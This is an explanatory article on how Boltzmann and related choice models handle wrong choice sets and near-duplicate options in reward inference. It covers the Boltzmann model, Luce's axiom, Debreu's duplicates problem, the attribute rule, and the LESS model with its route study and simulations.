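# Wrong choice sets and near-duplicate options in probabilistic models of human choice

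## How a model of human choice uses the options that were not chosen

Reward inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what she does. The learner, which may be a robot, a program or a human analyst, observes a choice and looks for the preferences that would best explain it. The learner also needs to know how reliably the person picks what she likes best, and what else she could have picked. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives an example in which the learner has the alternatives wrong. A supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a cheap one with dull packaging and more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that believes she saw both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

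The robot's error concerns a pack that the shopper neither bought nor considered. The robot recorded her purchase and did its calculation correctly. The form of the choice model explains how an option that played no part in her decision can affect the result this much.

### The Boltzmann model

An option can be a pack of peanuts or a whole course of behaviour, such as a path through a grid or a motion of a robot arm. Roboticists call a course of behaviour a trajectory and treat it as one option. An option's reward depends on its features, which are measured properties such as price, weight, path length or distance from an obstacle. The learner tries to infer the reward parameters θ, which are the weights on those features. In the simplest case, the reward r(c) of an option c is the weighted sum of its features. The choice set C contains the options the person chose from.

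The Boltzmann model assumes that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The denominator is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, the model's choices are completely random when β is zero and become perfectly optimal as β goes to infinity. But β cannot be inferred from choices alone. As Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only the product of β and the rewards. In practice, a learner often fixes β and interprets θ in the resulting units.

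Pitis calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard way to model people when inferring a reward from their comparisons of a language model's outputs.

The usual reason for using an exponential comes from economics. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), a study of how children infer other people's preferences, presents it. The argument assumes that people always take the option they value most, but that part of the value comes from features only they can see. If the hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), an observer who sees only the remaining features will find that choices obey the Boltzmann formula. It also assumes that each option's hidden value is independent of the others'. That is reasonable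 for a car and a train, but much less so for two nearly identical paths, which probably share any hidden merit.

Given the formula, the learner can reason backwards with Bayes' rule. It starts from prior probabilities P(θ) and arrives at a posterior, its probabilities over θ after seeing the choice:

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) × P(θ).

Observing a choice multiplies the odds of one candidate value θ₁ over another, θ₂, by the ratio of the choice's probability under θ₁ to its probability under θ₂. This ratio is close to 1 for a choice that nearly everyone would make, so the learner learns almost nothing from it.

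People seem to draw inferences in much this way. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed participants 47 choices between bundles of items and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item, X. Participants gave the top rank to a choice of X alone over four other single items. They ranked a choice of a bundle of X and three other items over a single item fourteenth from the bottom. Jern and colleagues explain the low rank by noting that, if the items are candies, most people would take four over one whatever their tastes. Their model, which inverts the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at one, matched the participants' judgements. A later experiment in the same study found that participants did not expect others to pick the best option every time, which supports a finite β.

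### Explicit and implicit choice sets

Jern and colleagues could print the choice set next to each choice, but everyday behaviour comes with no such list. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a framework in which the learner interprets any piece of human behaviour by specifying the set of options from which the person chose and a grounding function, which translates each option into a robot trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is necessary because the reward applies to trajectories, and many human signals are not trajectories. A type of behaviour is a reward-rational choice if the learner can model it, after this translation, as an approximately reward-maximising choice from the set.

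In a comparison, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one, so the choice set is explicit and the grounding function leaves the options unchanged. In a demonstration, the person performs the task herself, and the implicit choice set is every trajectory she could have demonstrated. Switching a robot off also has an implicit choice set, whose two options are pressing the off button and leaving it alone. The grounding function maps pressing the button to whatever the robot had done up to that moment followed by standing still, and it maps leaving the button alone to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The robot learns from being switched off that its plan was bad only because its model includes the option of letting it continue.

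Jeon and colleagues use a grid with a rug and a goal to illustrate how much the unchosen options contribute to what can be inferred about the reward. They work in the limit of very large β, where each choice imposes the hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other option in C. If a person compares two paths to the goal and prefers the one around the rug to the one over it, the comparison rules out all rewards under which the rug is a good place to walk. It gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out the same rewards, and also those that make the goal undesirable, because the unchosen options include paths that never reach the goal.

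An implicit set is attractive because a person's single demonstration counts as a comparison with far more alternatives than anyone could show her. Jeon and colleagues also call the implicit set risky, because the learner does not observe it. The learner instead works with an assumed choice set, the options it treats as available to the person, which may not match the real one.

Researchers who study human inference have to make the same guess. Lucas and colleagues applied the Boltzmann model to an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. The box held only red discs for some children, 50% red discs for others and 18% for a third group, with blue flowers making up the rest. Each child was then shown a disc, a flower and an unfamiliar toy, and had to pick the one the puppet liked. The procedure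 ran twice with different toys. On average, the children chose the puppet's toy 0.96 times out of two when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times at 50% and 1.67 times at 18%. The puppet's actions were the same in all three conditions, and only the toys left in the box differed.

The model reproduced the pattern with one discrepancy. In the model, a choice from the box full of discs was uninformative, because a choice among identical toys has the same probability under every θ, but the children leaned slightly towards the disc. This lean was not statistically distinguishable from chance, so it may mean nothing. Lucas and colleagues suggested, however, that the children might have assumed that Squirrel could have done something other than take a toy. Adding one unobserved option to every choice made the choice from the full box mildly informative and moved the predictions closer to the data.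 If their explanation is right, the lean should vanish when the experimenter makes it clear that the puppet has to take something, which they proposed as a test.

### What one extra option does

In the Boltzmann formula, the numerator contains only the reward of the chosen option, and the other options affect the result through the normaliser. The normaliser gains a term if the learner wrongly includes an option and loses one if it wrongly leaves an option out. A near-duplicate, an option so similar to another that people treat the two as roughly one, also adds a term, as large as that of the option it resembles. Wrong choice sets and near-duplicates are errors with different causes, but both change the normaliser, and a single identity describes their effect.

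Take an assumed choice set C that contains the chosen option c, and add one more option d. Let Z₁ be the normaliser over C under θ₁, and let w₁ be the term exp(β r(d)) that d contributes under θ₁. Before the addition, the probability of c was exp(β r(c)) / Z₁. Afterwards it is exp(β r(c)) / (Z₁ + w₁). The numerator has not changed, so the probability has shrunk by the factor Z₁ / (Z₁ + w₁). Now w₁ / (Z₁ + w₁) is simply the probability p₁ that a person with parameters θ₁ would choose d from the enlarged set. The factor is therefore 1 − p₁. The same steps under θ₂ give 1 − p₂, and dividing one by the other yields

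new odds of θ₁ over θ₂ = old odds × (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂).

Pitis uses the same rescaling in the other direction. Removing an action that the agent chooses with probability π multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 / (1 − π).

The multiplier has a plain meaning. The quantity 1 − p₁ is the probability that a person with parameters θ₁, looking at the enlarged set, takes something other than d. So the learner updates exactly as if it had received a report that the person considered d and rejected it. The formula has no way to tell an option that she weighed up and declined from one that sat unseen at the back of the shelf. (The separation is this clean because the Boltzmann model obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available.)

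If the learner omits an option that the person considered and rejected, it fails to apply the multiplier to the odds. If it adds several options at once, p₁ and p₂ become the total probabilities of choosing any of them. The assumed set must include the chosen option. Otherwise the learner has observed a choice that its model rules out and, as Freedman and colleagues note, can at least detect that its assumptions are wrong.

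### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and each option has a single feature. The reward parameter θ is either +1, so that more of the feature is better, or −1, so that less is better, and the learner initially assigns the two values equal probability. The person picks an option with feature 1 over an alternative with feature 0. The probability of that choice is e / (e + 1), or 0.731, if θ = +1, and 0.269 if θ = −1. The posterior probability of +1 is therefore 0.731, or odds of 2.718 to 1.

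Now suppose that the learner adds an option with feature −1 to the assumed set. A person with θ = +1 would choose it with probability 0.090, and a person with θ = −1 with probability 0.665. The multiplier is 0.910 / 0.335, or 2.718, and the posterior on +1 rises to 0.881. If the learner instead adds an exact duplicate of the chosen option, the two probabilities are 0.422 and 0.212, the multiplier is 0.733, and the posterior falls to 0.666. The person's behaviour is identical throughout. Other additions give other results:

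| Feature of the added option | Probability of choosing it if θ = +1 | Probability of choosing it if θ = −1 | Multiplier on the odds of +1 | Posterior on +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing added) | – | – | – | 0.731 |
| −1 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 2.718 | 0.881 |
| 0 (copy of the rejected option) | 0.212 | 0.422 | 1.364 | 0.788 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 (copy of the chosen option) | 0.422 | 0.212 | 0.733 | 0.666 |
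| 2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.306 |

Adding the option in the row for 0.5 changes nothing, even though a person would choose it almost a third of the time. This follows from the identity because p₁ and p₂ are equal, so rejecting the option is equally likely under both hypotheses and is evidence for neither. An option that nobody would choose under either hypothesis is harmless for the same reason, since both probabilities are close to zero. An added option matters only if its probability of being chosen differs between the candidate values of θ, however attractive it is.

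The inference gets worse quickly further down the table. With an option of feature 2 in the set, the chosen option sits midway between the two alternatives, and the learner's posterior equals its prior. With feature 3, the learner favours −1, even if the person's true θ is +1 and she never noticed the third option. With feature 5, the posterior on +1 would fall to 0.063. The posterior on the true θ can get arbitrarily close to zero, because its odds are multiplied by 1 − p₁, which is close to zero when the true θ makes it almost certain that the person would have chosen d.

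### Back to the peanuts

The shopper is an example of this worst case. If she considered only the flashy pack, the Boltzmann model gives its purchase a probability of one under every θ. The purchase then provides no information about θ, so the correct posterior is the prior. Now suppose the learner adds the dull pack to the choice set. For illustration, assume that a shopper who cares about peanuts and money would choose the dull pack 95% of the time, and a shopper who loves packaging would choose it 5% of the time. The purchase of the flashy pack then multiplies the odds that she is the first kind of shopper by 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. A learner that began with even odds becomes 95% sure that she loves packaging, only because it included a pack she did not see.

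If she overlooks the dull pack every week, a learner that treats her purchases as independent choices applies the same factor every week, so more data make the mistake worse. A higher assumed β also makes it worse. At β = 0 every option is equally likely under every θ, so p₁ and p₂ coincide and a wrong choice set does no harm, though the learner also learns nothing. As β grows, a slip becomes less probable under the model. In the limit of hard constraints, one overlooked option that the true θ ranks above the chosen one eliminates the true θ. Freedman and colleagues sorted choice-set errors into classes in gridworld experiments and found that some errors led to inferences that pointed directly away from the truth, while some other classes did no harm on average.

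Copies of the chosen option have a milder effect: they weaken the evidence from a single choice but don't change which hypothesis it supports. Adding n exact copies adds n to the reciprocal of the choice's probability, whatever θ is, so the hypothesis that gave the choice the higher probability before the addition still does so afterwards. In the worked example, nine further copies reduce the posterior on +1 to 0.551, and ninety-nine reduce it to 0.506. It approaches one half as more copies are added. Recording only that the person took one of the identical options gives the same posterior, because the number of identical options multiplies the probability under both hypotheses and cancels from the odds. Copies of a rejected option, however, can shift the odds in either direction, and when a learner pools several choices, those with many near-duplicates lose influence relative to those with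 few.

The two errors also need different fixes. The learner who misjudged the shopper had the wrong list of options, and a correct list would solve the problem. With near-duplicates, the list may be accurate and the person may have seen everything on it, but she did not reject each copy separately, so the weights need to change. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) introduces a model, LESS, that divides each option's Boltzmann weight by its feature density, which is roughly the number of available options with similar features.

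Copies of an option should sometimes count. The boxes with 50% and 18% red discs held the same two kinds of toy, but the children drew a stronger conclusion from the second, which had more blue flowers. They were probably right, because a puppet that doesn't care which toy it gets will mostly draw the most common kind, so five discs in a row from a box of mostly flowers call for an explanation. Someone walking round an obstacle, however, may choose a side first and give little thought to how many slightly different paths there are on each. The Boltzmann formula counts every copy in both cases, and whether that is a mistake depends on how the person chose.

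## Three similar routes around an obstacle

The Boltzmann formula came to robotics from mathematical psychology. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu objected to how it treats near-duplicates. Bobu and colleagues applied his objection to trajectories and derived LESS from an economic theory developed to address it. They tested LESS by asking people online to pick a route around an obstacle. Every route was on the screen, so the choice set was known and only the treatment of near-duplicates was in question.

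### Luce's choice axiom and the duplicates problem

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option c has a fixed positive value v(c), and that a person picks it from a choice set C with probability

P(c | C) = v(c) / Σ v(c′), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

In Luce's model, the probability of choosing an option is its value v divided by the sum of the values of all available options. If an option's value is the exponential of β times its reward, this is the Boltzmann model. McFadden (1976) explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that Luce derived this formula by taking the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as an axiom. In the formula, the odds of choosing c over d are v(c) / v(d), which don't depend on any other option.

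The property is convenient because an analyst who knows how people choose between pairs can predict how they choose from any larger set. It is also very restrictive. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call a person's choices independent if, when two groups of options face the same rivals, the group she is more likely to pick from doesn't depend on what those rivals are. They prove that Luce's formula is the only rule with independent choices when the options are varied enough.

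Debreu objected that people do not choose this way when some options are nearly the same. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) notes that the options in his original example were the Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. In the version that became famous, a traveller takes a car and a blue bus equally often, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. Luce's formula now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the car falls from 1/2 to 1/3. On Debreu's view, the car should stay at 1/2 and the two buses should share the rest. But then the odds of the car over the blue bus rise from 1 to 2 when the red bus is added, which violates IIA. Economists call this the duplicates problem.

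Changing the values assigned to the buses would not solve the problem. McFadden shows why with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. On average, people in his example are indifferent between the pony and either bicycle, and between the two bicycles, so every pair splits evenly. When all three are available, half of them choose the pony and a quarter choose each bicycle. Suppose a model gives each option a single score and computes the probabilities from the scores alone. It must score the pony above the first bicycle, because more people choose the pony when all three are available. It must then predict that people choose the second bicycle less often when the alternative is the pony than when it is the first bicycle, but they choose it half the time in both cases. To fit these choices, a model must represent which options resemble each other, and adjusting the rewards or β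 cannot add that information.

### A choice in two stages

Gul and colleagues keep Luce's formula but apply it to attributes. In their attribute rule, each option is a bundle of attributes, and each attribute x has a value w(x). A person first picks an attribute from all those present in the choice set, with probability proportional to its value. She then picks one of the options that have this attribute, with probability proportional to the attribute's intensity in each option, a whole number that is usually 0 or 1. An option can be reached through any of its attributes, so its probability is a sum:

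P(c | C) = Σ [w(x) / W(C)] × [s(x, c) / S(x, C)], where the sum runs over the attributes x of c.

Here W(C) is the total value of all attributes present in C, s(x, c) is the intensity of attribute x in option c, and S(x, C) is the total intensity of x across the options in C.

Gul and colleagues illustrate the rule with a train and three buses of different colours. If "bus" has value 3 and "train" has value 2, a person who faces one bus and the train takes the bus 60% of the time. When she faces all three buses and the train, the first stage still gives "bus" 60%, and the second stage divides this equally among the buses, 20% each. The train's share stays at 40%. Luce's formula with the same values would give the train 2/11, or 18%.

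Options can also overlap in part. In another of their examples, one airline flies to two equally attractive destinations, a second flies only to the first destination, and a third only to the second. The traveller cares only about where she goes. When she chooses between the first two airlines, half the time she wants the second destination and takes the first airline. The other half, either airline will do and she splits evenly, so the first airline gets 3/4. With all three on offer, it gets 1/2. Luce's formula cannot match both numbers, because if the first airline gets 3/4 against each of the others alone, the formula gives it 3/5 when all three are on offer.

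Whether two options are duplicates depends on the person choosing. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options. For a traveller who cares about colour, the red and blue buses are not duplicates, even if they are mechanically alike. Gul and colleagues also prove that, if the options are varied enough, an observer can recover the relevant attributes and their values from choice probabilities alone. This distinguishes the attribute rule from the nested logit models of econometrics, which also group similar options but require the analyst to specify the groups.

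### From attributes to LESS

Bobu and colleagues adapt the attribute rule to trajectories in two steps. The first step is to decide what the attributes are. They treat the complete list of a trajectory's feature values as one attribute, so that each trajectory has exactly one, and they set the attribute's value to the exponential of the reward. This is possible because the reward depends only on the features. With one attribute per trajectory there is nothing left to sum over, and the rule becomes

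P(c | C) = [exp(r(c)) / Z*] × [1 / n(c)].

Z* is a normaliser that counts each distinct list of features once, and n(c) is the number of trajectories in C with the same features as c. (The formula has no β because Bobu and colleagues absorb it into the reward.) If no two trajectories have the same features, n(c) is always 1 and the rule is the Boltzmann model. Trajectories with identical features count as a single option and share its probability equally.

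Exact identity is too strict a test in a continuous space. Two motions of a robot arm that differ by a millimetre will usually have slightly different features, and the rule would treat them as two unrelated options. The second step therefore replaces the count n(c) with a sum of similarities. The similarity s(c, c′) must be symmetric, can't be negative, and takes its largest value when the two trajectories have the same features. Summing it over all available trajectories gives the feature density of c, written D(c), and LESS is

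P(c | C) ∝ exp(r(c)) / D(c), with D(c) = Σ s(c, c′), where the sum runs over every c′ in C.

In a continuous space, integrals replace the sums. If s is 1 for identical features and 0 otherwise, D(c) equals n(c) and this rule reduces to the first. When four routes are equally good, with one to the left of an obstacle and three close together on the right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 1/4. In Bobu and colleagues' illustration, LESS gives 1/2 to the left route and 1/6 to each of the others.

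Because of the second step, LESS loses a guarantee that the attribute rule has. Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule describes a possible population of people who each maximise some ranking of the options, and in such a population a new option can never make an existing one more popular. In LESS it can. Take a left route and a right route of equal reward, and add a poor route on the right with half their exponentiated reward and a similarity of 0.61 to the good one. The good right route now has a density of 1.61 and a weight of 0.62, and the poor one has a weight of 0.31. Together they weigh 0.93, less than the good route did alone, so the probability of going left rises from 50% to 52%. People do sometimes choose in ways that the attribute rule cannot produce. In the attraction effect, known from marketing experiments, an inferior product raises the sales of a better one that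 it resembles. LESS does not reproduce this effect here, because the poor route lowers the probability of the good route it resembles and raises that of the left route.

### How similar is similar?

Bobu and colleagues measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve over the distance between two trajectories' features:

s(c, c′) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−‖φ(c) − φ(c′)‖² / 2σ²).

Here φ(c) is the list of c's feature values, and the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as alike. The factor in front is the same for every pair and cancels from the choice probabilities. The similarity falls to 0.61 of its peak at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

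The predictions depend heavily on σ. Suppose the four equally good routes have a single feature, their sideways position, with the right-hand routes one unit apart and the left route ten units from the middle one of the three. LESS then makes the following predictions:

| Bandwidth σ | Relative similarity of neighbouring right-hand routes | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
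| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

If the bandwidth σ is very small, no two routes count as similar, and LESS gives the Boltzmann prediction of 0.25. If σ is very large, all routes count as equally similar, so their densities cancel and the prediction is again 0.25. The correction works only if σ lies between the spacing of routes within a group and the distance between groups.

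Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically from a finite sample of trajectories. They add up each trajectory's similarities to the sample and pick the σ that maximises the sum of the logarithms of these totals. This is equivalent to fitting a smooth density to the sampled features by maximum likelihood. As printed, the formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. A usable fit therefore has to leave that term out or set a lower bound on σ.

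σ is fitted to the trajectories alone, without data on human choices, so it describes how the options are spread out in feature space, which may not match how similar they seem to a person. Gul and colleagues define duplicates by people's choice behaviour, whereas in LESS what counts as a duplicate depends mostly on the designer who selects the features, much as it depends on the analyst in a nested logit.

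### The route study

Testing the two models requires knowing how much people like each route, which an experimenter can't dictate. Participants may follow an instruction to take a short path and still prefer to go left or keep well clear of the obstacle. Bobu and colleagues therefore measured these preferences in a control group. If the control group chooses left λ times as often as right when there is one route on each side, then the exponentiated reward of the left route is λ times that of the right one, whatever the reasons for the preference. This holds in both models because two dissimilar options have the same density. The ratio λ is then enough to predict what people will do when the right side has more routes.

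Participants saw a grid in their web browser with a start, a goal and one obstacle in the middle. The control group had three routes. Two were equally short and mirrored each other across the grid's diagonal, one passing to the left of the obstacle and one to the right. The third was longer and went through the obstacle. Bobu and colleagues used it to catch people who had not read the instructions. The experimental group saw the same three routes and two more on the right, with the same colour, length and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

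Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 3 who failed the attention test. The experimental group had 37 people, leaving 40 for the control group. In the control group, 47.5% went left, so λ is 0.475 / 0.525, or 0.905.

The Boltzmann model gives the three right-hand routes a weight of 1 each and the left route a weight of 0.905, so it predicts that 0.905 / 3.905, or 23%, of the experimental group will go left. For LESS, Bobu and colleagues set the density of the left route to one and that of each right-hand route to three. The three right-hand routes then have a combined weight of 1, so LESS still predicts that 47.5% will go left, compared with the 41% who did.

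A chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts lie from predicted ones, found a significant difference from the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4). A non-significant difference does not establish that a prediction is correct, especially with only 37 people, so Bobu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which measures how large a discrepancy the data can exclude. They had no prior view of how large a discrepancy would matter in practice, so they reported the smallest bound at which the test succeeds at the 5% level, which was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for Boltzmann. These bounds are straight-line distances between the observed and predicted pairs of probabilities, and they correspond to about 16 and 28 percentage points in the share going left. LESS did better, but the data do not exclude an error of up to about 16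 points in its prediction.

The comparison across all four routes was weaker. People who went right favoured the route that keeps most to the grid's rightmost column, whereas both models predict an even split among the three right-hand routes. The chi-square statistic was 9.72 for Boltzmann, again significant, and 5.76 for LESS, with p = 0.12. The paper prints one degree of freedom for these tests, but four categories have three, and the p-value of 0.12 is correct for three. Only 0.72 of the 5.76 comes from the split between left and right, and the rest from the uneven choices among the right-hand routes. The equivalence bounds moved closer together, to 0.29 for LESS and 0.36 for Boltzmann. Bobu and colleagues suggest that people cared about something outside the models, such as distance from the obstacle.

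The Boltzmann model could still be right if people liked the two added routes far less than the original right-hand route. For the model to predict 41%, each added route would need less than a sixth of the original's weight, and more than three quarters of the people who went right would have taken the original route. Bobu and colleagues did observe a preference among the right-hand routes, but they describe it as slight.

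### The control group and the hand-set densities

The tests treat the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from 40 people, 19 of whom went left. Another 40 people might easily have produced 40% or 55%. Bobu and colleagues do not adjust for this, but their figures make an adjustment possible. The 41% corresponds to 15 of 37 people, and these counts reproduce both chi-square values for left against right. Comparing the two groups directly, with sampling error in both, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the Boltzmann prediction and 0.54 for the LESS prediction. The evidence still favours LESS, but the test no longer rejects the Boltzmann model at the usual 5% level.

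The same counts can be used to estimate how many separate options the three right-hand routes amounted to. The number is three under the Boltzmann model and one under LESS. The best estimate is 1.3, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 3.3, so the data are much closer to LESS but don't rule out either model. They are also compatible with a mixed population. If 30% of people picked evenly among the four routes and the rest followed the LESS prediction, 41% would go left.

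Another weakness is that the densities of one and three assume perfect grouping, in which the right-hand routes are exact copies of each other and have nothing in common with the left one. Bobu and colleagues did not obtain these densities from the kernel or from a fitted bandwidth, so the study tests the idea of grouping similar routes, not the complete LESS formula. The four routes are equally long, so if path length were the only feature, they would all have the same density and LESS would make the same predictions as the Boltzmann model. To separate the left route from the others, the features must include the side of the obstacle, even if the reward does not depend on it. Bobu and colleagues accept this and let features that do not affect the reward count towards similarity.

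The study used one layout, in which the routes formed two visible clusters, and each person made a single choice from a short list of drawings. Bobu and colleagues call such data simplistic and ask for studies in more realistic settings, though they note that the true reward is hard to know in those settings. Transport researchers face the same problem with drivers on real road networks, where routes overlap, and use a related adjustment called a path-size correction.

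### The reward a learner would infer

So far the models have predicted choices from known preferences, whereas a learner infers preferences from choices. The estimates below show what a learner would infer from the percentages in Bobu and colleagues' paper. They follow from those percentages by simple arithmetic but do not appear in the paper. Each estimate is the reward of the left route minus the reward of a right-hand route, in units where β is 1 and with all right-hand routes equally good. "Grouped" means LESS with densities of one and three.

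| Choices the learner sees | Share going left | Difference inferred with Boltzmann | Difference inferred with the grouped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route on each side | 47.5% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Three routes on the right | 41% | +0.73 | −0.36 |

The control group's choices imply a difference of ln(0.475 / 0.525), or −0.10, which is practically no preference. From the experimental group's choices, a learner with the grouped model infers ln(0.41 / 0.59), or −0.36. A learner with the Boltzmann model first divides the 59% among three routes and infers ln(0.41 / 0.197), or +0.73. By that estimate, people like the left route about twice as much as any route on the right, although most of them went right. The Boltzmann learner would then predict that 68% of the control group went left, but 47.5% did. The grouped model would predict 41%.

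The 95% interval for the grouped estimate runs from about −1.0 to +0.3, which includes zero. The interval for the Boltzmann estimate runs from about +0.1 to +1.4, so an analyst using the standard model would report a statistically significant preference for the left that the control group does not show.

The preference appears because the Boltzmann model gives unequal weight to the two kinds of choice. If all four routes are assumed to be equally good, the left route has a probability of 1/4. Each choice of it then raises the estimated difference with a weight of 0.75. Each choice of a right-hand route lowers the estimate with a weight of only 0.25, because two close substitutes were also available. Fifteen people going left therefore outweigh 22 going right, by 11.25 to 5.5. In the grouped model every choice has a weight of 0.5, so the 22 outweigh the 15, by 11 to 7.5. The Boltzmann model's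 unequal weights can thus reverse the conclusion when the learner pools choices from both sides.

With three routes on the right, the Boltzmann learner infers a liking for the left whenever more than 25% of people go left, and the grouped learner does so whenever more than 50% do. They reach opposite conclusions for every share in between. Their estimates differ by ln 3, or about 1.10, whatever the share is, and by ln n when there are n routes on the right. A larger study would narrow the intervals around both estimates but would not bring the estimates closer together.

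## Simulated teachers in crowded and sparse regions

The route study used a control group to measure how much people liked each side of the obstacle. That works for a handful of routes but not for thousands of possible trajectories. To check inferred rewards in larger problems, Bobu and colleagues replaced people with simulated teachers, programs that produce demonstrations from a reward chosen by the experimenter. The learner sees only the demonstrations, and the experimenter can compare the learner's posterior with that reward.

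### Two teachers and two learners

Bobu and colleagues simulated two teachers, each with its own choice model. One drew its demonstrations from the Boltzmann model and the other from LESS, which divides each option's Boltzmann weight by its feature density. A Boltzmann learner and a LESS learner then each inferred the reward from each teacher's demonstrations, giving four teacher-learner pairs. Each teacher produced 1,200 sets of demonstrations, from eight true rewards with 150 random seeds each.

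With each teacher, the learner whose model matched the teacher's was more accurate, so LESS inference did better with the LESS teacher and Boltzmann inference did better with the Boltzmann teacher. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that which learner does better depends on the teacher. The test for it gave F(1, 1199) = 965.06, where a value of about 3.9 is enough for significance at the 5% level.

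An F value this large partly reflects the number of simulated sets, which is easy to increase. If the test paired the two teachers' sets, judging by its 1,199 degrees of freedom, the combined advantage of matching averaged about 0.9 of its own standard deviation. That is a large effect, but the mismatched learner may still have done just as well in many individual sets. The 1,200 sets also come from only eight rewards, so the F value is weak evidence of how the result would carry over to other tasks.

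Bayesian theory predicts the direction of the result. If the true reward is drawn from the learner's prior and the demonstrations from some choice model, no learner can, on average, give the true reward a higher log probability than one that applies Bayes' rule with that same model. The simulation therefore measures how much this log probability falls when the learner assumes a different choice model. It cannot show which model people follow, because no people took part.

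The paper's abstract reports that inference is more accurate with LESS, which is true for a teacher who follows LESS. The route study addresses whether people resemble that teacher.

### Learning too little and too much

Bobu and colleagues use feature density to explain why the mismatch hurts inference. They claim that Boltzmann inference draws too weak a conclusion from demonstrations in dense regions, where many trajectories have similar features, and too strong a conclusion from demonstrations in sparse regions. They illustrate this with two example sets of demonstrations, one from each kind of region.

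The Boltzmann formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner considers a slightly higher weight θ on one feature. The log probability of the chosen option c then changes at the rate

β × (φ(c) − φ̄),

where φ(c) is the amount of the feature in c, and φ̄ is its average over the choice set, with each option weighted by its probability under the current θ. If c has more of the feature than the average, the choice is evidence for a higher weight, and the evidence is stronger the further c lies from the average. The same expression holds for LESS, because feature density does not depend on θ, but the two models have different averages.

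With ten options at feature value 1, one option at feature value 0, a starting θ of 0 and β = 1, the Boltzmann model's average feature value is 10/11, or about 0.91. A demonstration of one of the ten options raises θ at a rate of only 0.09, while a demonstration of the single option at 0 lowers it at a rate of 0.91. If LESS treats the ten as copies of one option, its average is 0.5 and both rates are 0.5. The Boltzmann learner therefore learns less than the LESS learner from demonstrations in the crowded region and more from those in the sparse region, as Bobu and colleagues claim.

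### Clusters of identical options

Rohin Shah, who wrote the peanut-example paper with Freedman and Dragan, found the claim plausible and set out to check it. He simplified the problem by replacing LESS's graded similarities with clusters of options with identical features. A person who follows LESS then chooses a cluster with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward and picks one of its members at random.

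The Boltzmann model has the same two stages, except that it multiplies each cluster's weight by the number of options in it, so a cluster with n members and reward r has weight n × exp(r). (As in LESS, β is part of the reward here.) In both models, the second stage has the same probability under every θ, so the learner gains information only from which cluster the person chose.

Shah shows that a choice does not change the learner's mind more just because the model makes it rare. Bayes' rule compares the probability of the choice under θ₁ with its probability under θ₂, so if a model makes the choice ten times rarer under both, the ratio and the posterior stay the same. The claim therefore can't rest on the intuitive argument that a choice from a small cluster should change the learner's mind more because the Boltzmann model gives small clusters a low probability.

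Write E₁(k) and E₂(k) for the exponentiated reward of cluster k under θ₁ and θ₂, and n(k) for its size. If the person chooses cluster c, the Boltzmann learner's odds are

new odds of θ₁ over θ₂ = old odds × [E₁(c) / E₂(c)] × [Σ n(k) E₂(k) / Σ n(k) E₁(k)], where both sums run over all clusters.

The LESS learner uses the same formula with every n(k) set to 1. The size of the chosen cluster cancels from the first bracket, so the two learners can differ only in the second bracket, which compares the normalisers.

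Shah uses the second bracket to explain why the claim usually holds. Suppose θ₁ fits the choice better than θ₂ because it gives the chosen cluster a higher reward. If that cluster is small, its high reward adds little to the Boltzmann normaliser for θ₁. That normaliser is then probably small compared with the one for θ₂, which moves the odds further towards θ₁ than under LESS. Shah adds that this isn't guaranteed, because the other clusters also contribute to both normalisers.

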